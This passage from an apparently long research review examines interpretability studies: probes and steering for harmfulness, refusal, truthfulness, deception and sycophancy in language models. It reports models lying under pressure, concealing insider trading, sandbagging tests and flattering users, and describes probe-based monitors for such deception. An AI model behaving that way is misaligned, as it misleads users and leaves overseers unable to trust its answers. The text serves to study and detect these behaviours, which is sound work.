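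With about 100 prompts, those refusal rates mean roughly one refusal and seven, so the difference between them is uncertain. The contrast between 60.6 points and one refusal is much harder to attribute to chance. Part of that contrast could come from the method, because the refusal test also steered the tokens after the request and counted only answers with set phrases such as "I cannot". The models also agreed less about refusal than about harm. Their category rankings correlated at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.59, and the last is below the roughly 0.62 needed for significance at the 5% level with 11 categories.

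Other models show a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in a multilingual model, the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the change in activations that accompanies refusal was at most 0.10 in magnitude at every layer. The model distinguished harmful from harmless requests best at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal kept growing in later layers.

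Reblitz-Richardson found cosines between the refusal and moral disapproval directions of 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama-3.1 and 0.32 in Qwen2.5. At the token where the model commits to a reply, activations vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so even unrelated directions can have cosines of 0.4. The low values therefore show only that the comparison detected no link. Zhao and colleagues' steering test is stronger evidence that refusal and moral disapproval are separate.

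A probe for harmfulness may combine different categories of harm. If its harmful examples are all requests that the model refuses, it may also combine the model's classification of a request as harmful with its refusal to answer.

### Do later layers compute general harm from the categories?

In a third experiment, Park and colleagues added a residual at one layer and measured how well activations at later layers aligned with those layers' general vectors. Each residual was perpendicular to the general vector at the layer where they added it. Most residuals still increased the later alignment more than five random directions did on average, and the increase usually peaked when they added the residual in the middle to later layers. Larger pushes had a stronger effect.

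This could be a sign of a computed sum, in which later layers add up the categories to get a level of general harm. But a simple sum makes a different prediction. Write each category vector as

v_c = g + p_c

where g is common to all 11 categories, and the p_c are equally long and perpendicular to g and to one another. The mixed pairs draw about equally on every category, so the general vector is approximately the average of the category vectors, g + p̄, where p̄ is the average of the p_c. Removing it from v_c leaves

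residual_c = p_c − p̄

A push along the malware residual adds 10/11 of a unit of malware and subtracts 1/11 of a unit of each of the other ten categories, so the total stays the same. If later layers added the categories with equal weights, the residuals would have no effect on general harm. With unequal weights, some residuals would raise general harm and others would lower it, and the effects would roughly cancel across categories. Park and colleagues found mostly positive effects, which fit neither prediction.

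They make more sense if a category's level can't fall below zero. A harmless prompt contains no malware, fraud or hate, so subtracting a little of each does nothing, while adding malware raises general harm. Later layers would then compute something closer to whether any harm is present than to a sum of the categories. This argument is approximate because the general vector came from a separate set of pairs, and because the strongest pushes were 60% as long as the activations, which may disrupt the network in other ways.

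A similar limit could hide effects in the first experiment. The model already judged the harmless requests to be harmless, so a residual that made them seem even safer would have appeared to do nothing.

Park and colleagues' result could also arise without any such computation. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that a direction for self-harm rotates across a network's layers. The cosine between directions in neighbouring layers was 0.76 to 0.92, but between directions in the first and last thirds of the network it was only 0.14 to 0.38. The residual stream carries an added vector forward, so a residual that is perpendicular to the general-harm direction at layer 10 may overlap with the general-harm direction at layer 20. But this overlap should again raise alignment for some categories and lower it for others, so it does not easily explain why most effects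 were positive.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) measured how general harmfulness develops with depth in four families of models. The study fitted a separate harm direction at each layer and calculated its cosine with the activations at the last token. For harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was near zero up to about layer 8, rose through the middle layers, and reached about 0.4 or more in the late layers. For harmless prompts, it stayed near zero on average. Prompts involving social stereotypes first crossed the study's threshold at about layer 19, while requests that disguised their harmful purpose crossed it at about layer 7. These results fit a network that builds a general signal from more specific information, but the cosine would also rise if the network represented one harmfulness variable more strongly at each layer.

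Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives more direct evidence from the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It uses a replacement model, which approximates the original with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. Some features responded to particular harms, such as backdoors in hacking, and were active mostly in ordinary text. These had positive connections to features that responded to many kinds of harmful request, typically in conversations with a user. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about separate harms during pretraining, and that later training connects them to general "harmful request" features.

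If that is right, the parts exist first and the network computes the general variable from them. The evidence is indirect, because the connections belong to the replacement model and Lindsey and colleagues present the training history as a hypothesis. Their examples show that the computation can't always be a sum over topics. Claude will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but not for cleaning with both, because the mixture produces a toxic gas.

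A further steering experiment could distinguish a total from a signal that any one harm can trigger. Suppose the malware and fraud directions have equal effects on general harm when each is added alone at full strength. Adding both at half strength should then have about the same effect as either one alone if later layers add up the categories, but only about half that effect if they respond only to the strongest one.

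## Truthfulness across kinds of statement

Truth labels also group different kinds of statement. "Paris is in France", "a triangle has three sides" and "Peter Pan can fly" are all true, but we would check them against an atlas, a definition and a play. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether language models represent the truth of such statements along a single direction.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that large enough models do. They used simple statements about the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. In LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later compared this result with a classifier that used only the statements' wording, which was right 49% of the time after the same transfer.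 Negation caused more trouble. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that truth probes can fail on sentences containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the failure by adding a second direction:

activation = average + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G separates true from false statements in the same way whether they are affirmative or negated, while the separation along t_P reverses between the two.

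True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the cosine between these two differences is

(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / (‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²)

When t_P is longer than t_G, the cosine is negative, and a difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements gets negated ones backwards. When the lengths are equal, the probe performs at chance on them. Training on both kinds of statement isolates t_G. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted t_G once in Qwen3-32B, on statements about cities and translations and their negations. That direction separated true from false perfectly among both affirmative and negated statements, and reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 in 15 fine-tuned models without refitting.

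### Disagreement about how general the direction is

Two studies from June 2025 reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, using seven sets of questions that included general knowledge, biology and school maths. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probes transferred between similar sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between other sets. Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5, which the researchers describe as nearly orthogonal. Probes trained on six sets did not work well on the seventh.

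"Orthogonal" is too strong, because even a cosine of 0.3 is far larger than would be expected between two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The label also differs from the one Marks and Tegmark used. A model that has just produced an answer may represent its confidence in that answer, which may differ from whether a statement in its input is true.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard.

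The choice of layer may explain part of this pattern. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes transferred well to negated statements.

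The relative strength of the two directions from Bürger and colleagues reversed over the same layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and t_G dominated after that. If these shares reflect squared lengths, the formula above gives a cosine between the affirmative and negated directions of about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional subspace as a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth. Bao and colleagues probed the 8B models at layers 12 and 13, where transfer to negated statements should be close to switching from failing to working. The same models might have passed on more topics if probed a few layers later.

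Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for city statements and their negations were first opposite, then perpendicular, then aligned. They suggested that earlier layers represent something like close association. "Paris" and "France" are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a probe for association would get negated sentences backwards. In LLaMA-2-70B, the probability assigned to city statements correlated with their truth at 0.85 when they were affirmative and −0.63 when they were negated. An early-layer "truth" probe may therefore detect something other than truth.

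Poulis and colleagues also found that transfer depends on how much work it takes to check a statement. A probe trained on a two-city version of the task had an AUROC of only 0.57 on claims such as "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany", while a probe trained on the five-city version reached 0.82. But a probe for sums with a single operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, averaged 0.96 on simple factual statements at layer 25. Arithmetic and geography seem to have little in common at that layer except something close to correctness.

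The prompt also affects the probes. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the simple factual statements, the new probes were almost perpendicular to those trained without the question, but transfer from single-operation sums to those statements became perfect.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specific truth directions coexist, along with directions that work for some kinds of statement but not others. They built datasets for five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie.

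| Dataset | Honest case | Dishonest case |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a = c | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Calling a wrong action wrong | Calling it "not wrong" |
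| Sycophantic lying | The user suggests the model's original answer, and the model repeats it | The user suggests another answer, and the model switches to it |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The model has to play a dishonest person and states a falsehood | The model has to play a dishonest person and states a truth |

For the sycophantic cases, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and maths questions, first without any hint and then with a short biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. The model agrees with the expert in both the honest and dishonest cases, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting agreement. In the expectation-inverted cases, the user has asked for a dishonest character and expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie.

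The logistic probes were trained on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the tokens of each response. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of case it was trained on. Probes for the five kinds of truth also transferred well to one another. For example, the probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. On the two kinds of lie, the AUROC of these probes fell to about 0.55. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each one as the best individual probes.

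Wording may account for some of the transfer among the five. A language model wrote most of the false statements by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not". If a third of the false statements and none of the true ones contained "not", detecting that word alone would give an AUROC of 0.67. That is too low to explain 0.99, but a wording-only baseline like the one in *How High Is 0.6?* would measure how much such cues contribute.

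On the expectation-inverted cases, a probe that tracked only the literal truth of a statement should have an AUROC near 0, because the true statements are labelled as lies. The actual value was near 0.5, which suggests that the instruction to play a dishonest person changed what the probes tracked. A probe trained on these cases scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, as it would if it partly tracked literal truth with the sign reversed.

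The joint probe also cannot match its training labels using literal truth alone, because true statements are labeled honest in five datasets and dishonest in another. "Honest" is therefore a composite label here, and the probe has to combine truth with information about the situation, much as the XOR probes described earlier combined two unrelated properties.

### Why failed transfer does not rule out a shared direction

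Ying and colleagues argue that a model may have a general truth direction even if a probe trained on one kind of statement transfers poorly to others. In their account, the probe uses whatever separates true from false in its training statements, and a strong cue specific to those statements can outweigh a weaker general one. Several earlier studies had taken poor transfer as evidence that models have no general truth direction.

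For example, a network might have three activations that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, among true statements and among false ones. Truth raises the first activation by 1 in both definitional and empirical statements. It also raises the second by 3 in definitional statements and the third by 3 in empirical ones. A difference-of-means probe for definitional statements has weights of (1, 3, 0). On empirical statements, only the first activation helps the probe distinguish true from false, and variation in the second adds a lot of noise.

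| AUROC | Shared shift of 1 | No shared shift |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on its own kind of statement | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Probe on the other kind | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Joint probe on either kind | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Shared activation alone | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Transfer is poor at 0.59, even though the network has a shared variable that would separate both kinds of statement with an AUROC of 0.76. This supports Ying and colleagues' argument that failed transfer does not show that a shared variable is absent.

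The table also shows a weakness in their positive evidence, because the joint probe does almost as well when the network has no shared variable. In that case, the probe adds the two specific directions, just as a probe for the sum of three ratings adds the probes for the individual ratings. Ying and colleagues say that joint training confirms that domain-general directions exist. That is correct if a general direction is any direction that separates true from false statements well in every dataset, but such a direction can exist even if the network represents each kind of truth separately.

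Azizian and colleagues obtained a similar result but drew the opposite conclusion. A probe trained on all seven of their question sets performed only slightly worse than seven separate probes, and about as well as a probe made by adding the seven together. They took this to confirm that the seven directions are approximately orthogonal, since overlapping directions should interfere with one another when added.

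Training on some datasets and testing on one left out is a better test, because a sum of specific directions should not help with a kind of statement that contributed nothing to it. The results are mixed. Azizian and colleagues found large drops in performance. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reported better results with probes trained on more than 40 datasets. On tasks absent from training, these probes were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than the better of two baselines, the model's own evaluation of an answer and the probability it assigned to the answer. The transfer Ying and colleagues found among the five kinds of truth is much stronger evidence of this sort, but for sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying they have only the joint probe.

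### A cosine that predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues also asked why some probes transfer and others do not. They compared each probe a with the probe b trained on the target dataset, using the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the target data. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the measure is the correlation between those scores on that data.

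Across pairs of datasets, this cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine between the definitional and empirical probes was near zero even though transfer between them was almost perfect. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably along fewer than 200. Two probes can differ greatly in the other dimensions without this affecting their scores, but the ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally.

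In a follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derived the relationship. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each class. If the scores in each class are normally distributed and the classes are equally large, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

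where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the best probe separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is approximately

s / √(4 + s²)

Both formulas give S-shaped curves that bend in similar places, so a plot of AUROC against cosine is almost a straight line. Near the middle of the curves, AUROC is about 0.5 + 0.56 × cosine. For s = 1, the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76.

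The fit held in three models and for other labels, such as gender, with an R² of at least 0.93. For the ordinary cosine, R² fell as low as 0.06. The Mahalanobis cosine was less accurate when difference-of-means probes were the reference, with an R² of 0.79. It also requires labelled examples from the target dataset, and anyone who has those can measure transfer directly.

The finding weakens arguments for separate truth directions that rely on low ordinary cosines, including Azizian and colleagues' argument. In their data, the ordinary cosine explained only 35% of the variance in how much performance a probe lost on another task. But a high Mahalanobis cosine does not show that two probes read the same variable, because probes that read different variables will also give similar scores if those variables rise and fall together in the test data.

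### Removing general directions and then specific ones

To separate general from specific directions, Ying and colleagues repeatedly trained probes and removed the probes' weight directions from the activations. They call the method Stratified INLP, after the earlier iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

1. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction, and trained another joint probe on what remained, until they had five general directions.
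2. They did the same for smaller groups. They removed three directions shared by definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, then six shared by all of these except logical statements.
3. From what was left, they extracted four directions for each dataset separately.

The first general direction had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical statements and higher accuracy elsewhere, up to 1.00 on an insider trading benchmark. The later general directions also worked across datasets. Most of the directions from the last step were accurate on their own dataset and close to chance on the others.

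The specific directions are good evidence against a single common cause. If one variable were behind every kind of truth, any trace of it that remained should have been readable in the other datasets too. The paper gives the number of directions removed before the last step as 14 in the main text and 21 in the appendix, but specific directions remained either way.

The five general directions are harder to interpret. Suppose the network had only one direction for each kind of truth and no shared variable. The first joint probe would be a weighted sum of those directions. Once it was removed, the same weighted sum of what remained would be zero, so no new probe could classify every kind correctly. Finding several joint directions in a row therefore seems to require more than one specific direction per kind.

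But as with the harmfulness probes, removing a probe's weights can leave most of the difference between true and false statements in place, so the next joint probe may read the same variable again. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is not ideal for erasure and say they used it to find several accurate directions.

In a stricter test, they used LEACE to erase whatever linearly predicted truth for one of the five kinds of statement, then retrained all the probes. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance, while the others still had perfect scores on their own data. A probe might still transfer to some kinds of statement but fail completely on others, depending on which kind the researchers had erased. This suggests that some kinds of truth share directions that others do not.

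The perfect scores alone would be weaker evidence. According to the follow-up, the best direction for each dataset separates true from false statements by more than 20 standard deviations. If an erasure fitted to definitional statements removed 85% of a gap of 20 standard deviations in empirical statements, the remaining 3 would still allow an AUROC of 0.98. Small differences in how the network represents one variable for each kind of statement could therefore be enough to keep the other probes accurate. Those differences would not easily explain why transfer failed for some pairs but not others.

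Ying and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of shared and specific directions that could reproduce all these transfer results. The solution relied mostly on directions shared by three to six datasets, rather than one direction for all of them or a separate one for each. They call this a mathematical validation of their hypothesis, but the method favours shared directions. It penalises a direction equally whether one dataset uses it or six do, so one shared direction adds a smaller penalty than six specific ones.

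### Steering along general and specific directions

For the steering test, Ying and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

They extracted one general direction and 14 specific ones from a larger collection of datasets and added each to the model's activations at layer 15. The specific directions raised the measure by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

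These effects are small. An increase of 0.05 makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, and a decrease of 0.07 makes it about 7% less likely. Both effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11) and minimal when it favoured the wrong one. Steering therefore changed the model's confidence more than it corrected mistakes. The helpful directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

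Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the general direction is a superposition of specific directions, and only the specific ones affect the model's output. The general direction would then be useful for monitoring but not for steering. The second is that the test favours the specific directions, because most of them came from datasets of facts and the test is also about facts. The general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and steering along the specific sycophancy direction reduced the measure even more than steering along the general one.

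The second explanation fits the results better. If the effects of small pushes add up, a sum of directions should have a negative effect only if at least one of them is harmful, and the sycophancy direction is an obvious candidate. Researchers could check this by extracting a general direction from the factual datasets alone and repeating the test.

How the directions are built may also matter. Ying and colleagues use probe weights, which *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found less suited to steering than directions closer to the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark had already seen a large gap between the two methods in LLaMA-2-13B. They built directions from statements about cities and the negations of those statements, then used them to change the model's judgements of Spanish translations. On a scale where 1 means that the model becomes as confident that false statements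 are true as it is for true ones, the difference of means reached 0.85 and logistic probe weights only 0.33.

So a truth direction from one topic can change a model's judgements about another, at least when the prompt asks for "TRUE" or "FALSE". Recalling the answer to a question may depend on different information. The direction that Marks and Tegmark used may not have represented only truth, because a direction that only distinguished likely from unlikely text reached 0.70 in the same test.

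### The shift after post-training

Ying and colleagues repeated the transfer tests on base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Probes for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B. In the assistant versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for Llama-70B and 0.59 for Llama-8B. The ordinary cosine is unreliable for comparing base and assistant models, but this drop in transfer does not depend on any cosine measure.

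The researchers suggest that this shift may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence is only a correlation, and it depends partly on how they fitted the probes. In two Qwen models, the alignment between sycophancy and the other kinds of truth fell only when they used a much stronger penalty on large weights. Post-training made sycophantic lying harder to detect with a probe trained on ordinary facts, but a probe trained on sycophantic lying still detected it, so the information was still present in the assistant models.

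## Deception and sycophancy as scores over different behaviours

An honesty score can combine behaviours that have even less in common than different kinds of truth. Under pressure, a model may state a falsehood or leave out the one fact that matters. It may also hide how it knows something, flatter the user, or deliberately give wrong answers on a test of its abilities (sandbagging). A general deception probe would have to detect all of these behaviours, and probes trained on ordinary facts already miss much sycophantic lying.

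### How one benchmark scores honesty

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared what models state under pressure with what they state in reply to neutral questions. In one example, the model plays a spokesperson for Boeing, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The neutral questions establish the model's belief, B, and the answer under pressure gives its statement, S. The answer is a lie if S ≠ B, and

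honesty score = 1 − (examples with a lie / all examples)

The 1,500 examples fall into six kinds, including denying well-known facts, inventing statistics and standing by an earlier lie. Ren and colleagues deliberately left out lies of omission. They also do not count a model as lying when it evades the question or has no consistent belief, which makes a large difference to the scores.

| Model | States its belief | Lies | Evades or has no belief | Honesty score |
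|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% |

Llama 3.2 1B has the best score of the three, although it is the least likely to state its belief. When it committed to an answer, it lied 49% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score therefore combines honesty with evasiveness and ignorance. Ren and colleagues also report results that exclude examples where a model had no belief, because a model that knows more has more beliefs to contradict.

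A single score can also hide uneven changes. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering raised the MASK score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to 81.2%. The gains were largest for known facts and facts given in the prompt, and smaller for statistics.

### Probes for sixteen kinds of deception

A probe trained on one simple kind of lie can sometimes detect much more elaborate ones. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to tell whether a model had been instructed to be honest or deceptive while it stated simple facts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on datasets in which a model concealed insider trading or sandbagged.

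Natarajan and colleagues tested whether the instructions used in training matter. They put the same factual statement after an honest and a dishonest instruction, and left out the last five tokens so that the probe had to detect the effect of the instruction rather than whether the statement turned out to be true. They wrote separate pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffing, concealment and forgery. For concealment, the dishonest instruction told the model to hide how it knew things or to omit relevant context.

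The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC across 2,000 probes. The layer, the set of facts and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3%. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B IT on five of the ten test datasets. The default instructions are those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

| Test data | Default probe | Best of the 16 targeted probes |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
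| Writing disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Standing by an earlier lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The best instructions often made intuitive sense. Probes for concealment worked best on sandbagging, and a probe for giving convenient rather than accurate answers worked best on known facts. The average AUROC over all ten datasets was 0.689 for the default probe, 0.721 for the best single alternative, and 0.797 when the best targeted probe was used for each dataset. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that an organisation should decide which kinds of deception worry it most, then train and test probes for those.

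The average of 0.797 is optimistic, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. But the choice was not just luck, since the probe they picked on half of a dataset was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The large gain on known facts is less impressive than it looks, because reversing the default probe would have raised its AUROC from 0.374 to 0.626, though someone monitoring a model would not know in advance that the probe needed reversing.

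It is also unclear whether the 16 probes detect 16 different things. On new examples written for each type, the matching probe was among the best three for eight types, compared with about three expected by chance. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85, which suggests a shared signal. The "counterfeit" probe differed from all the others, even though its dishonest instruction (to make up fake sources or evidence) means almost the same as the one for forgery (to fabricate details or evidence). Some of the differences between probes may therefore come from the wording of the instructions rather than the type of deception.

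The default probe's 0.518 on sandbagging is far below the 2025 result, and the choice of model and test data may explain much of the gap. Results on insider trading also differed in a later study, *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), where a similar probe trained at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct ranked honest answers above lies. However, *Rift* (2026) reports that deception probes transferred well between two prompt formats in related models, with an average AUROC of 0.873. It concludes that much of the signal is shared across models, formats and languages, but that it is partly entangled with the structure of the prompt.

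### Deception with and without an instruction

Models that deceive users in practice usually do so without an instruction to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared deception with and without such an instruction in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The instructed prompts contained a fact and an instruction to answer honestly, fabricate something or omit something. The spontaneous prompts contained a fact and a reason to hide it, but no such instruction. In one, a faulty guard had injured a factory worker, and reporting this would bring heavy fines. Another model classified each answer as honest, a fabrication or an omission.

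| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Spontaneous deception | 0.98 | 0.93 |

These figures are balanced accuracies, the average of a probe's accuracy on honest answers and its accuracy on deceptive ones. Probes transferred well in both directions, but better from spontaneous to instructed deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also works on more obvious cases.

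Transfer between instructed and spontaneous deception was much more lopsided when the probes also had to tell fabrication from omission. Probes trained on spontaneous deception identified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. Probes trained on instructed deception identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, though they classified almost all the honest answers correctly. The two situations seem to share a signal for deception in general, while the signals that distinguish its types depend more on the situation. At layer 35, the cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions.

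Steering with instructed directions also worked on spontaneous prompts. Adding the instructed fabrication direction raised the average fabrication score on these prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. Luikham concludes that instructed directions are generally better for steering, but the spontaneous omission direction worked slightly better than the instructed one on spontaneous prompts, both for increasing omission and for reducing it.

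The best position for detecting deception was not the best for changing it. The next table compares directions and probes from spontaneous deception at two positions. Steering was towards honesty, so the scores should fall.

| Position | Probe accuracy | Omission score (49.7 before steering) | Fabrication score (6.2 before steering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.53 | 14.0 | 3.6 |
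| Tokens of the response | 0.93 | 55.2 | 20.4 |

The direction from the last token of the prompt reduced deception the most, even though a probe at that token could barely predict deception in the response. The direction from the response, where the probe was accurate, made fabrication worse and changed omission no more than random directions did. This may be because the average difference at the end of the prompt is small compared with the variation between prompts. A probe would then perform poorly, but steering could still have a strong effect because it scales every direction to the same length.

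Luikham's steering experiments do not show whether fabrication and omission are separate variables, because the study reports the effect of the fabrication direction only on fabrication, and of the omission direction only on omission.

### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) made that kind of cross-comparison for three behaviours in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. Suppose a user says, "I believe 18 − 12 = 5." The model shows sycophantic agreement if it repeats the answer 5 even though it gives 6 when asked neutrally. If the user says 6 and the model agrees, that is genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise means calling the user brilliant, whichever answer the model gives. The researchers varied correctness, agreement and praise independently in nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts, and built a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour.

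In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. The other four models tested had a similar pattern.

The cosine could fall from 0.99 to 0.07 even if the network represents only one kind of agreement. It might have one variable for whether the answer agrees with the user and another for whether the user's claim is true. Sycophantic agreement would then combine "agrees" with "claim is false", and genuine agreement would combine it with "claim is true". If the two variables have perpendicular directions of lengths a and t, and all four combinations are equally common, the cosine follows the same formula as for affirmative and negated statements, (a² − t²) / (a² + t²). It is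 0.99 when t is 7% of a, and 0.07 when t is 93% of a. The cosine could therefore drop simply because the model represents the truth of the claim more strongly in its middle layers.

Selective steering may be stronger evidence because it tests what the model's output depends on. If praise and sycophantic agreement came from one variable for pleasing the user, steering towards praise should also make the model agree with more false claims. The table gives the average change in the steered behaviour and the largest change in either of the others, in percentage points.

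| Steered behaviour | Qwen3-30B: intended change | Qwen3-30B: largest side effect | Llama-3.1-8B: intended change | Llama-3.1-8B: largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The result is convincing for praise. Before steering, the models almost never agreed with false claims, so sycophantic agreement could have risen a lot, but it hardly rose in Qwen. It rose more in Llama, though this side effect was still only a fifth the size of the intended effect.

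The evidence is much less convincing for the two kinds of agreement, sycophantic and genuine. The researchers kept only questions that the model could answer, so it already agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. They then steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. Steering a single variable for agreement would give the same result, because raising it could only add agreement with false claims and lowering it could only reduce agreement with true ones.

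Vennemeyer and colleagues ran two better tests. In the first, they removed the directions of the other two behaviours before steering each one. Each behaviour still changed selectively, which would be surprising if one variable controlled both kinds of agreement. In the second, they steered Qwen on harder questions about common misconceptions, where half of its answers agreed with misinformation. Steering towards sycophantic agreement increased it by 2.9 points and genuine agreement by 0.1. Steering towards genuine agreement increased it by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. This pattern supports separate variables, but the effects are small and come from a single layer.

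A direction built from pooled examples can affect both sycophantic agreement and agreement with facts, even if the network distinguishes them. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct opposite opinions on the same topic, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse, and called agreement sycophantic if the model mostly agreed with both. Activations for the two kinds of agreement varied along largely different directions. But steering along the average difference between disagreement and agreement reduced sycophantic agreement by 89% and agreement with facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%, from similar starting levels. Someone who tested only the sycophantic answers would have thought the steering had worked as intended.

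### What a pooled detector can tell us

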